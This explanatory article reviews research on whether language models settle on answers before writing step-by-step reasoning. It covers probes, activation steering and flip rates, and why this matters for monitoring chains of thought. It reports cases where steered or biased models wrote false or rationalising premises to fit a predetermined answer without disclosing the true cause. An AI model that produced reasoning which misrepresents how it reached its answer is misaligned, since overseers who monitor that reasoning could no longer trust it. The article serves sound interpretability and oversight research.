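# Steering a language model's internal answer and observing whether its written reasoning follows

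## What is being steered, and what could the written reasoning do in response?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often write out their reasoning step by step before they answer a question. In some of these models, researchers can predict the answer from the model's internal state before it writes the first step. They can also push that state toward the opposite answer while the model writes, then check whether the final answer changes and whether the written reasoning changes with it. The direct evidence is limited to three studies from 2025 and 2026, all of small, openly available models.

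Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, gave five such models several kinds of yes-or-no question, including whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Without steering, one model wrote a true premise about the footballer Lionel Messi and correctly answered that the sentence was implausible. Cox and colleagues then repeated the question while pushing the model's internal state toward "plausible" throughout the reply. This time the model wrote in its reasoning that Messi is a basketball player, and it answered that the sentence was plausible.

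The researchers changed an internal quantity associated with the answer, and the model wrote a false premise in its reasoning before the answer, although the prompt contained nothing false. The model may well have settled on the answer first and then produced a reason to fit it, but a single case is compatible with several other explanations. Telling them apart requires some idea of what that quantity is.

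### The internal state

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, based on the question and its own text so far, and adds one token to the text. The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one, and passes it through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, this vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no computing itself. Each layer reads from the vector, computes something and adds the result back, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's original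 encoding and everything the earlier layers have added.

Each layer adds its output to a running sum, so that output stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. A researcher can also add a vector to the sum at one layer, and later layers will receive it along with everything else. Attention heads, which are components inside the layers, copy information from one token's residual stream to another's. When the model writes its final answer, it can therefore use what it computed at earlier tokens as well as the words themselves.

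An activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token. It can be pictured as a point in a space with very many dimensions, and a direction is a fixed way of moving that point. An answer direction is one along which the activations for questions the model will answer "yes" sit further than those for questions it will answer "no". These activations are taken at the last token before the reasoning starts, which in Cox and colleagues' prompts is the colon after "Let's think step by step". A probe, meaning a simple classifier, uses the answer direction to predict the answer. Steering pushes the model towards an answer by adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs. The multiple is the steering coefficient, α, and its sign sets which answer the push favours; in the Messi case α was 8. Because any large enough push can disrupt a model, the relevant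 comparison is with a control direction, a vector of the same size that is unrelated to the answer.

The name "answer direction" is slightly too specific. Cox and colleagues doubt that a model has a dedicated representation of "my answer is A", or of the implausibility of one particular sentence about Messi. They think it more likely that the direction represents a general concept, such as "implausible" or "anachronistic", which determines the answer once it is active in the context of a given question. On that view, the answer can still be called pre-committed, because the activations already encode it before the written reasoning begins. But steering a concept as broad as plausibility could easily change more than the answer.

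### Faithful and post-hoc

The step-by-step text is the model's chain of thought, and its faithfulness is how closely it reflects the process that produced the answer. Faithfulness matters now because developers monitor chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported in September that the reasoning of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

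Post-hoc reasoning is reasoning that the model writes after its answer is already settled. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful and that other reasoning can be unfaithful, although post-hoc reasoning has more ways of being unfaithful. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) describes in *The Case for CoT Unfaithfulness Is Overstated* how post-hoc reasoning could be perfectly accurate. If a question is easy, the model may work out the answer in a single pass through its layers, and the chain of thought may then describe that working accurately without influencing the answer.

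The word "answer" also has two meanings, which nostalgebraist distinguishes in a reply to a commenter. It can mean the text at the end of the model's response. The reasoning cannot depend on that text, because the model writes from left to right and has not produced it yet. "Answer" can also mean the value that the answer will take, whenever the model settles on it, and the reasoning can depend on that. Lanham and colleagues note that the reasoning coming before the answer in the text does not establish that it came first causally.

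### Which could depend on which

Perhaps the written reasoning produces the answer. An early signal of the answer may still exist, but it would only predict the answer, as a barometer predicts rain without causing it. Steering along the answer direction should then change the final answer no more often than steering along a control direction does, and the text should not start to favour the other answer.

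Alternatively, the early answer may shape the reasoning, which then produces the final answer (question → early answer → reasoning → final answer). Steering should then change the text first, with the model writing premises that favour the new answer and concluding accordingly, as it did with Messi. The final answer would still depend on the text, so restoring the original, true reasoning should bring back the original answer even with the early answer changed.

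If the early answer influences the final answer directly rather than through the written reasoning, then steering the early answer should leave the reasoning unchanged. Its premises should still be true, but the model should then give an answer that they do not support.

The early answer might also influence the text and the final answer separately, as in nostalgebraist's accurate transcript. Steering would then change both, and they would agree with each other. The result would look exactly like the Messi case, with the premise about basketball and an answer that fits it, but the premise would have had no effect on the answer. Only an experiment that holds the text fixed while changing the early answer, or the reverse, can show whether the premise affected the answer.

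These arrangements can coexist. When a transformer writes its answer, it can draw on the question, the written steps and its own earlier activations. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) consider a mixture of reasoning and explaining the most likely state of real models. If they are right, steering should flip some answers and leave others unchanged, and the text that accompanies a flipped answer should sometimes support it and sometimes contradict it. It would then be useful to know how much each source influences the answer, and how this varies by task and model.

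A probe's forecasts, however accurate, cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Imagine a strong maths student who sees the solution to an exam problem at a glance, but still derives it line by line and hands in whatever the derivation gives. Anyone able to read her first impression could forecast her exam answers almost perfectly, but would be wrong to say that the impression produced them. If it had been mistaken, the derivation would have corrected it. The forecasts would be equally good for a lazier classmate who has the same first impressions, hands them in as his answers and fills the space above with respectable-looking steps.

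We could tell the two students apart by tampering with their first impressions, which would change his answer but not hers. Steering attempts this kind of tampering in a model. The attempt is fairly rough because Cox and colleagues keep steering for as long as the model writes, which is closer to whispering the wrong answer in the student's ear for the whole exam.

### Tests that changed only the text

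The first experiments on this question steered models from the outside, by changing the prompt. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) added a bias to the prompt, such as a remark that the user believes a certain option is correct. The models' answers moved toward the bias, and their reasoning changed to match without mentioning the bias. In a comment under nostalgebraist's post, Reed recounts an example that uses the sentence "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen". The sentence makes sense in soccer, where the eighteen is the edge of the penalty area. But when the prompt suggests that the sentence is not sensible, the model writes that the phrase is uncommon in soccer.

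That closely resembles the Messi case. But the bias came in through the question, and the experiment doesn't show whether it fixed an answer before the reasoning began or influenced the reasoning sentence by sentence. Researchers also disagree about what it proves when the reasoning doesn't mention the bias. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that tests of this kind confuse an incomplete account with an unfaithful one. In some of the models they studied, more than half of the reasoning that such a test flagged as unfaithful counted as faithful on other measures.

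Lanham and colleagues edited the reasoning itself. They collected a 175-billion-parameter assistant model's reasoning on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, cut each text off after every sentence, and asked for an answer at each point. If restoring more of the text no longer changes the answer, the remaining text is probably post-hoc. On three of the sets, all science questions, the reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 60% on algebra word problems.

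A second test inserted a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning and let the model continue from there. The tasks ranked in almost the same order by how much their answers depended on the reasoning. This dependence had little to do with whether the reasoning improved accuracy. On a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil-service exam, reasoning raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet the answers depended on it more than on any other set except algebra.

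It is unclear how far such measurements generalise. Lanham and colleagues studied models from a single developer, and *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham et al., 2024) tests whether Lanham and colleagues' findings about model size hold for language models in general. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang et al., 2024) cites that work as a reason to doubt the measure, which can vary greatly under small changes.

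Bao and colleagues altered the instruction and the reasoning in turn, keeping the other constant, and measured how each change affected the accuracy of the answers. With GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, they found opposite patterns on two tasks. On grade-school word problems, replacing the numbers in the reasoning with random ones cut accuracy from 74.2% to 1.8%, while a false hint in the instruction made no real difference. On the addition of long numbers, random digits in the reasoning barely mattered (78.2% to 76.4%), but the false hint cut accuracy to 22.8%. They call the first pattern reasoning and the second explaining, in which the model writes steps to suit a latent belief about the answer.

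In the follow-up, Fu and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers come closer to the first pattern, though the result still depends a good deal on the task. On addition, random steps lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, one of those models, from 99.6% to 27.8% but barely changed that of the older GPT-4. On multiplication, GPT-4 was more dependent than R1, falling from 81.6% to 4.0% while R1 fell from 99.0% to 65.2%.

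Nobody had observed the latent belief; it was inferred. An answer that survives damage to the reasoning need not have existed before the reasoning. nostalgebraist illustrates the problem with an imaginary experiment. A machine takes control of a woman's voice and makes her say that everyone in France speaks Italian. It then makes her say "The language most commonly spoken in Paris is" and releases her just before the last word. If she says "French", the experimenter records that her answer did not follow from her stated reasons. This is true, but we learn very little from it about how she normally thinks.

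It also does not show when she thought of "French". She may have had it in mind from the start, or she may have thought of it only when she got her voice back. The same uncertainty applies to a model, because the question is still in its context at the end of a doctored text and it can compute the answer afresh there. To find out whether the answer was there earlier, researchers have to examine the activations when the reasoning begins.

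## How is the answer found inside the model before it has written any reasoning?

When a model reaches the colon after "Let's think step by step", it has processed the whole question but written nothing, so its activations at that token depend only on the prompt. Any difference in those activations between prompts it will later answer "yes" and prompts it will later answer "no" therefore exists before the reasoning begins.

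Cox and colleagues look for this difference by averaging. They let a model answer 500 training questions in full, reasoning included, and record its activation at the colon each time. They then sort the recordings by the answer that the model eventually gave, whether or not it was correct. The average of each group is a point in activation space, μ_yes or μ_no, and the answer direction w is the difference between the two means:

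w = μ_yes − μ_no

Anything that all the activations share, for instance because the prompts share most of their wording, cancels in the subtraction. Details peculiar to single questions mostly average out. Each new question then gets a score, which is the cosine similarity between its activation x and the direction:

cos(x, w) = (x · w) / (‖x‖ ‖w‖)

The score is high when x points in roughly the same direction as w, however long either vector is.

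An example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose that activations had two dimensions instead of thousands, and that three questions the model answered "yes" had the activations (5, 1), (6, 3) and (7, 2), while three it answered "no" had (2, 6), (3, 7) and (4, 5). The means are (6, 2) and (3, 6), so w = (3, −4), a vector of length 5. The first of four new questions has the activation (6, 1). Its score is (6 × 3 − 1 × 4) / (6.08 × 5), or 0.46. The others follow in the same way:

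| Activation (invented) | Score | Model's later answer |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 1) | 0.46 | yes |
| (4, 3) | 0.00 | no |
| (3, 4) | −0.28 | yes |
| (2, 5) | −0.52 | no |

If every "yes" question is paired with every "no" question, the AUC is the fraction of pairs in which the "yes" question has the higher score. Three of the four pairs here are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.0. Only the order of the scores matters, so the score of 0.00 in the second row doesn't mean the model was undecided.

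The length of w matters for steering because adding w once to the average "no" activation gives the average "yes" activation. The coefficient of 8 in the Messi case therefore moved the activations by eight times the gap between these two averages.

### Four kinds of yes-or-no question

Cox and colleagues tested the method on five instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests but not specially trained to reason at length. Two are Google's Gemma 2 models (2 and 9 billion parameters) and three are Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models (1.5, 3 and 7 billion). Besides answering the sports questions, the models judged whether a sentence contains an anachronism (such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima), whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a statement follows from a few premises. Each task had 500 test questions, and every prompt included four worked examples.

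The models chose between options (A) and (B). Cox and colleagues randomised which letter stood for "yes" and sorted the activations by the answer's meaning, so the direction cannot simply be a preference for one letter. The table gives the average accuracy across the five models and the lowest and highest AUC.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC before reasoning |
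|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 78.4% | 79.6% | 0.988–1.000 |
| Social Chemistry | 85.8% | 85.6% | 0.993–0.998 |
| Sports Understanding | 72.2% | 81.5% | 0.808–0.961 |
| Logical Deduction | 68.6% | 78.2% | 0.688–0.878 |

The AUC is above 0.9 for 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Five of the six exceptions are on Logical Deduction, and the other is the smallest Qwen model on sports. The figures are slightly inflated because, for each combination, Cox and colleagues report the layer that scored best on the test questions. Choosing the layer on separate data would hardly change an AUC of 0.99, but it might slightly lower an AUC of 0.69.

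The early signal is weakest on the logic questions, where reasoning helps most. Gemma 2 9B answers 65.4% of them correctly without reasoning and 89.6% with it. In one question, a blue book is to the right of an orange book, which is to the right of a black one, and the model must say whether the black book is leftmost. This requires combining two relations, which is probably easier when the model writes them down one after the other. If the model works out many of these answers only as it writes, no probe could find them at the colon. On Anachronisms and Social Chemistry, reasoning hardly changes the average accuracy, which suggests that the models can usually answer just as well after a single pass over the question.

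I would not lean too heavily on this relation, though, since there are only four tasks.

 

Reasoning improves accuracy almost as much on Sports Understanding as on Logical Deduction (9.4 points against 9.7), yet the average AUC is 0.91 for Sports Understanding and 0.75 for Logical Deduction. Within the logic task, the relation reverses: Gemma 2 9B gains most from reasoning and has the highest AUC, while Gemma 2 2B gains nothing and has the lowest. The smaller model is right on only about 62% of the questions with or without reasoning, and if some of its answers are close to guesses, the activations at the colon could not predict them. For the larger model, the prompts may partly explain the result. Cox and colleagues measured accuracy without reasoning on prompts whose worked examples contained no reasoning, but recorded the activations on prompts whose examples did. Those examples may help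 the model start on the problem before it writes anything.

### The decision to call a tool

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for an early decision about whether to call a tool, meaning a function made available to the model. Their main experiments use two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which are trained to write long reasoning before they answer. Each prompt contains a user's request and a list of tools. In one example, the user asks for a unisex hair salon in Pleasanton, and a suitable search function is available. In another, the user asks for the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool sets the volume.

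Instead of subtracting means, they trained logistic probes, which turn an activation into a probability:

ŷ = σ(w · x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of the activation. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the model's decisions as well as possible, and the probe predicts a tool call if ŷ is at least 0.5. The probability was 0.9992 for the salon example, where the model called the tool, and 0.16 for "Baby Shark", where it did not call it. A logistic probe can pick up combinations of entries that a difference of means would miss, but with thousands of weights it can also fit chance patterns in the training data. Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore trained each probe on four fifths of the examples and scored it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth had been used once for scoring.

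The researchers trained a separate probe for each position, from the last token before the reasoning to the first token after it. Before the first reasoning token, the AUC was above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. It then fell, reaching a low point about 5% of the way into the reasoning, and was close to 1.0 again by the end. In more than 80% of examples, the prediction from before the reasoning matched the prediction from the end of the reasoning.

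That agreement, above 80%, is well above what we would expect by chance. On When2Call, the larger of the two benchmarks, a tool call is the right choice in about 57% of examples. If the two readings were unrelated and each came out as "tool" at that rate, they would agree about half the time. In the up to a fifth of cases where the readings disagree, the probe may have misread the early state or the model may have changed its decision while reasoning.

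Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the dip reflects uncertainty that the reasoning introduces. It may instead result from which tokens are compared. The last token before the reasoning is part of a fixed template, whereas the token 5% of the way through the reasoning could be any word, and its activation may mostly represent what to write next. The tendency towards a tool call could be intact but stored at other tokens.

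Work on much larger models makes this plausible. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict the model's final answer to four-option questions at every point in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. The probes succeeded when they took a learned weighted average over all the tokens so far, but did little better than chance when they used only one token's activation.

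Boppana and colleagues also found with these probes that how early the answer can be read depends on the question's difficulty. On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly require recall, the probes predicted the final answer well from the start of the reasoning. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probes' accuracy started near chance and rose gradually as the model wrote. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1, it started near chance even on the recall questions. How hard a question is for the particular model therefore seems to matter more than its subject, which roughly fits the logic results.

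### The ends of the options

With multiple-choice questions, researchers can also look for the answer at the options themselves, because the model processes each option before it reasons. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports a correctness direction in models from three families, found on the last few tokens of each option and on the delimiter after it. A question with four options therefore gives four readings, each indicating how strongly the model represents that option as correct. Post-hoc reasoning was less common on questions that need step-by-step mathematics.

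Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found a similar signal at the line break after each option. They trained probes on school science questions, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. In the middle and late layers, the same probes perfectly separated right from wrong options on a simple task where the prompt states an object's colour and the model has to pick it out. Both models answered with only a letter, and Wong and colleagues caution that models may work differently when they write out their reasoning.

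Wong and colleagues also separated the choice of an option from the choice of its letter. After the last option, a probe could already predict which option the model would choose. To test whether the probe was detecting the option or the letter, they shuffled the letters and left the options in place. The probe could still predict the chosen option at that point but could no longer predict its letter, which became readable only just before the answer.

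A signal could be readable at some point in the text without affecting the answer from there. Wong and colleagues found that replacing the four-way signal for the winning option just after the last option hardly changed the answer, while replacing it at the final token before the answer had a large effect. The marks on individual options did affect the answer earlier on. Moving the mark from the right option to a wrong one closed 87% of the gap in the wrong letter's score for the Llama model and 45% for Qwen.

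However, a correctness mark cannot be the only way models answer such questions. *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, a LessWrong post, argues that a model must know the question when it processes an option to mark that option as correct. If the prompt lists the options before the question, the model cannot do this. Yet Llama 3.1 70B Instruct answered 91.8% of easy science questions correctly in that order, compared with 98.6% in the usual one. Across three combinations of Llama model and task, almost the same attention heads contributed most directly to the answer in both orders. The post acknowledges that the mark may help in some cases and that this comparison of heads could miss indirect effects.

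### A decision, or a property of the question?

The activations at the colon contain a great deal of information about the question, so any of these probes may be detecting whether the sentence is true or plausible rather than a decision by the model. Sorting the examples by the model's own answers only partly guards against this. Gemma 2 9B gets 88.6% of the Social Chemistry questions right when it reasons, so sorting by its answers is nearly the same as sorting by the correct ones. Wong and colleagues describe their probe's target both as the correct option and as the option the model will select, and on easy questions the two rarely differ.

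When a model gets a yes-or-no question wrong, its answer is the opposite of the truth, so its mistakes help show which of the two a probe detects. Qwen 2.5 1.5B answers only 67.2% of the anachronism questions correctly after reasoning. A probe that detected anachronisms perfectly, and nothing else, would predict this model's answers with an AUC of about 0.67 if the model's mistakes were spread evenly. The AUC could reach about 0.80 if half the sentences contained an anachronism and all the mistakes went the same way. Cox and colleagues report an AUC of 0.988. Unless many of the apparent mistakes are replies with no readable answer, the probe must be detecting something closer to how the model classifies the sentence than to the truth.

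The same calculation is less reassuring for Logical Deduction. Gemma 2 9B is right 89.6% of the time on that task, so a fairly good detector of the correct answer could reach the observed AUC of 0.878.

A more direct test would score the probe only on questions that the model gets wrong. A probe that detects only the truth would rank them backwards, with an AUC near 0, while a probe that detects the model's coming answer would stay near 1. Cox and colleagues do not report this score, though it would need no new experiment. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B on Anachronisms, the 500-question test set should include up to 164 such questions.

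Even a probe that predicts the answer well may be detecting the model's estimate of how anachronistic the sentence is, which the model turns into an answer only later. Reversing the question could help separate the two possibilities. If the prompt asked whether the sentence is free of anachronisms, the estimate would be the same but the answer would be reversed. A probe trained on the original wording would then predict the wrong answer if it had learned the estimate, and the right one if it had learned "yes" and "no". Cox and colleagues think the direction represents a general concept such as "anachronistic", which suggests the probe would predict the wrong answer.

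The doubt is more serious for tool calls because the prompt can reveal the decision. In When2Call, the list of tools is sometimes empty, and a probe could do well on those examples by detecting that. Esakkiraja and colleagues built their second benchmark by combining a set of requests that the available tools fit with a separate set that they don't, so a probe might succeed by telling the two sets apart. The informative examples are those in which the model calls a tool it shouldn't or fails to call one it should.

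Running the same prompt several times would show how often the answer is still undecided when the reasoning begins. Cox and colleagues generated their answers with some randomness, but the activation at the colon is identical every time the model receives the same prompt. If the answer varies between runs, the difference must have arisen during the writing. An AUC close to 1.0 suggests that this seldom happens on Anachronisms and Social Chemistry, since a probe reading that activation could not predict random differences that arise later. On Logical Deduction, repeated runs could distinguish answers that the model reaches only while writing from answers that it reaches every time but that the probe fails to detect.

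## How often does steering change the answer?

To find out whether a model uses the signal that a probe reads, researchers change that signal while the model runs and count how many answers change. The edit itself is one addition:

x′ = x + αw

Here x is the activation, w the answer direction and α the steering coefficient.

In the invented two-dimensional example above, w was (3, −4), and one question that the model answered "no" had the activation (4, 5) and a score of −0.25. Adding w once gives (7, 1), which scores 0.48, slightly higher than any of the "yes" questions in the example. Adding it eight times gives (28, −27), which is about six times as long as the original vector and scores 0.99. This vector points almost exactly along w, so its direction depends very little on the question.

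Most transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer uses it, so a very large push shrinks everything else in the vector. In a real model, the gap between the two averages is probably much smaller relative to the whole vector, so a coefficient of 8 would be a weaker push than it is here. The strength of a push depends on its length relative to the length of the activation, α‖w‖ / ‖x‖, which differs between models and layers, so a coefficient of 12 in one model can be a weaker push than a coefficient of 4 in another.

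### Where the push goes in

Cox and colleagues add the direction at every token the model generates after the prompt, in the layer where the probe predicted best. They leave the prompt's activations unedited, including the one at the colon, where they found the direction. The model's attention heads can still draw on the original signal there during generation, so steering has to outweigh that signal rather than replace it. Steering also continues while the model writes its answer, so a changed answer alone does not show that the reasoning played any part in it.

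Esakkiraja and colleagues read the tool decision with logistic probes, but they steer with a difference of mean activations, as Cox and colleagues do, taken just before the first reasoning token. They add multiples of this difference both while the model processes the prompt and while it generates its reply. Steering during the prompt can change how the model reads the request and the tool descriptions before it has decided anything. For example, if steering made a volume control look more like a music player, the model might call the tool even though the steering hadn't directly changed a stored decision.

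According to the abstract of *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks*, steering with the correctness direction made models write reasoning that supported the new answer. The abstract doesn't specify which tokens and layers the researchers steered or how often the answer changed, so the flip rates all come from the other two studies.

### Flipping a yes or a no

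For each task, Cox and colleagues collected questions that the model had correctly answered "yes" or "no". They steered the model toward "no" on the first group, using a negative coefficient α, and toward "yes" on the second. They tried coefficients up to 20 in magnitude.

Leaving out the questions the model got wrong makes the test harder, since every flip has to take the model from a right answer to a wrong one, against whatever it knows about the subject. But it also means that every error counts as a flip, so anything that makes the model worse at the task will raise the flip rate, even if it has nothing to do with the answer direction.

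In the abstract of the paper's first version, Cox and colleagues claimed that steering flipped the answer in over 50% of cases. In the revised abstract, they replaced this figure with "often". They also now claim that the flip rates substantially exceed those for control directions in most combinations of model and task, rather than all of them.

The revised claim is the better description. The flip rate varies with the coefficient, and differently for each of the 20 combinations of model and task, so any single percentage depends on which coefficient one picks. A 50% threshold is also a poor choice for a question with two possible answers, because a model that steering has reduced to guessing will disagree with its earlier answer half the time.

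Other kinds of collapse also give a flip rate of about 50%. Because Cox and colleagues randomised which letter stood for "yes", a damaged model that always wrote "(A)" would flip about half of its answers. A model that always answered "yes" would flip every answer in the "no" group and none in the "yes" group, which averages 50% if the groups are equally large. These kinds of collapse would not easily produce a flip rate well above 50% in both groups. A lower rate can also be good evidence if a control push of the same size changes far fewer answers.

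Some answers would change without any steering, because the models generate their replies with some randomness. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 80% of runs. If the first run is correct, the question enters the test, and a second run will give the other answer 20% of the time. The probe results suggest that this should be rare on Anachronisms and Social Chemistry but could be common on Logical Deduction. The flip rate at α = 0 would measure this, and it is the natural baseline for the rest of the curve.

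Cox and colleagues print six randomly chosen replies in which steering flipped the answer. The three from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the smallest of the three models, used coefficients of 2, 2 and 6, while the three from Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 3B used coefficients of 12 to 14 in magnitude. Qwen 2.5 1.5B had originally judged "telling on people" to be inappropriate, and a coefficient of 2, well below the upper limit of 20, was enough to make it call the action appropriate. Its answers may be less stable than the larger models' answers, or its answer direction may be longer relative to its activations.

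### When the reply stops making sense

Steering too strongly damages the text. Cox and colleagues plot the rate of parse failures, replies in which they could find no answer, alongside the flip rates. A pilot on Gemma 2 9B alone went no higher than a coefficient of 8 because stronger steering made too many replies incoherent and impossible to grade. (The pilot steered with the weights of a logistic probe, so its coefficient of 8 is not equivalent to 8 in the paper.) For several tasks, only a narrow range of coefficients could change the answer while leaving the reasoning coherent.

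Parse failures also affect the flip rate. If 40 of 100 steered replies contain no readable answer and 36 of the other 60 give the opposite of the original answer, the flip rate is 60% of the readable replies but 36% of all the questions. The readable replies are not a random sample either. They may come from questions where steering did the least damage or where the answer was easiest to state, and this selection becomes more severe as the coefficient rises.

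A reply can also be badly damaged and still contain a readable answer. One of the six printed examples asks whether "wishing that you were disabled" is appropriate, and Qwen 2.5 3B originally answered "no". When steered with a coefficient of 12, the model rambled about something called "choyevness" and then chose option (B), that the action is appropriate. This counts as a flip, not a parse failure. Steering seems to have both disrupted the model's language and moved its answer toward "yes", but the flip rate measures only the change in answer.

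### Adding and removing tool calls

Esakkiraja and colleagues measured two flip rates. The suppression rate is the share of cases in which the model originally called a tool and stops doing so under steering. The injection rate is the share in which it originally called no tool and calls one under steering. They measured each rate on 100 cases that they had not used to train the probes or compute the steering vector. Unlike Cox and colleagues, they did not require the original decision to be correct, so some flips may have corrected a mistake.

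The table shows results with the models' written reasoning switched on. With it off, Qwen3-4B changed its answer less often in nearly every setting. The second benchmark comes from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL).

| Model and benchmark | Size of coefficient | Suppression flip rate | Injection flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 4 / 8 / 12 | 10% / 26% / 49% | 16% / 38% / 62% |
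| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 4 / 8 / 12 | 6% / 12% / 26% | 11% / 32% / 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 4 / 8 / 12 | 10% / 9% / 11% | 3% / 13% / 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 10 / 20 / 30 | 9% / 27% / 58% | 29% / 52% / 79% |

Each figure is based on only 100 cases, so small differences mean little. For the 62% in the first row, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for the true value of a proportion, is about 52% to 71%. The paper is also slightly inconsistent. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, its table of flip rates gives 49% for suppression at the strongest setting, but its table of reasoning lengths lists 45 flips in 100 cases. Neither the interval nor the inconsistency threatens the main pattern that flips become more frequent as steering gets stronger in seven of the eight series.

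The exception is suppression in GLM-Z1-9B on When2Call, where the flip rate stays at about 10% when the coefficient triples. The probes predicted this model's decisions well, so a direction can carry a lot of information about a decision without giving researchers much control over it. With injection on the same model and benchmark, the flip rate was still rising at the strongest setting, so a larger coefficient might have flipped more of those cases.

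GLM-Z1-9B has much higher rates on BFCL, 58% and 79% at the top setting, but the coefficients there are two and a half times as large. Esakkiraja and colleagues raised them because the activations at the layer they chose were much longer than in the other settings, so the same multiple of the steering vector would have changed them proportionally less. The adjustment is sensible, but they do not report how large the added vector was relative to the activations, so it is unclear how much of the difference between 11% and 58% comes from the benchmark and how much from stronger steering.

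In the "Baby Shark" example, Qwen3-4B originally explained that it could not play the song. Under injection with a coefficient of 12, it set the volume to 100. Suppression had the opposite effect in the salon example. Instead of calling the search function, the model told the user that it needed more information, such as the city and state, even though the user had already named the city.

### Would any push have done the same?

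Both studies needed to show that the direction of the push matters as well as its size. Cox and colleagues compared the answer direction with random directions of the same length at right angles to it, applied in the same way and with the same coefficients. These random pushes disturb the model by the same amount without moving the activation toward either answer.

The control directions also flipped answers. Their flip rate rose with the coefficient and then levelled off near 50%, which is what guessing would produce on a yes-or-no task.

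The invented example shows how a push that favours neither answer could have this effect. A vector orthogonal to w = (3, −4) and of the same length is (4, 3). Adding it eight times to the "no" activation (4, 5) gives (36, 29). The component along w has not changed, but the score has gone from −0.25 to −0.03 because the vector is now seven times as long. Once the next layer has rescaled it, almost nothing of the original "no" is left, even though the control push added nothing in the direction of "yes". A model in that state might well answer at random, although a real push can do many other kinds of damage.

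A strong push along the answer direction must do some of this damage too, so the evidence for a specific effect is the gap between the two curves at the same coefficient. The gap is most informative where the control still flips few answers and most replies are readable, because general breakdown cannot explain why one direction changes many more answers there than another of equal length. It is less informative at the highest coefficients, where the controls are already close to 50% and many replies may have no readable answer. Cox and colleagues found a substantial gap in most combinations of model and task, which is good evidence against breakdown as a general explanation, though breakdown could still explain the results where the gap was small or absent.

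However, the comparison is not fully matched. Cox and colleagues tested the answer direction only on questions the model had answered correctly, but they did not limit the control directions in this way. The wrong answers probably include more near-guesses, which are easier to flip. If so, including them raises the control's flip rate and makes it harder for the answer direction to beat the control.

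Wrong answers could also lower the overall flip rate, if the model is confident in them and hard to move. The effect would be small, because only about a fifth of the answers are wrong on average. Suppose a control direction flipped 20% of all answers but none of the wrong ones. Its flip rate among the correct answers would then be 25%. This difference would not close a large gap, but it could matter in the combinations where the gap is narrow.

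Another useful control would be to steer by the same amount toward the answer the model already gives. If the answer direction works as intended, few answers should change. If steering mainly breaks the model, about half should change, as they would when steering in the opposite direction. Cox and colleagues steered only against the original answer, so their results do not include this control.

Esakkiraja and colleagues used a different control. They steered the tool decisions with a direction that separates true from false statements in ProntoQA, a set of artificial logic problems, and the flip rate was 0% for all models and benchmarks. This appears to be a much cleaner result than the random directions gave. The control also has an advantage over random directions, which may correspond to nothing the model uses. The true/false direction does carry information about a binary decision, though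 not the one the task requires.

But the control may have disturbed the model less than the steering did. The researchers report in a footnote that activations in the two settings had similar lengths (norms). The vectors they added could still have differed in length, because the difference between two average activations can be short even when the activations themselves are long. They also say they applied the control "during generation", while the tool-call steering covered the prompt as well. If the control was not applied to the prompt, it could not have changed how the model read the request.

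A rate of exactly 0% is a little surprising, because unrelated pushes that were strong enough flipped up to half of the answers in Cox and colleagues' experiments. Choosing between two letters is easy to disrupt, and a decision about whether to call a tool may be more robust, but a push large enough to cause general damage should have changed at least a few decisions. The result therefore shows that a disturbance of some size leaves the decisions unchanged, but not that the disturbance was as large as the one at the strongest tool-call settings.

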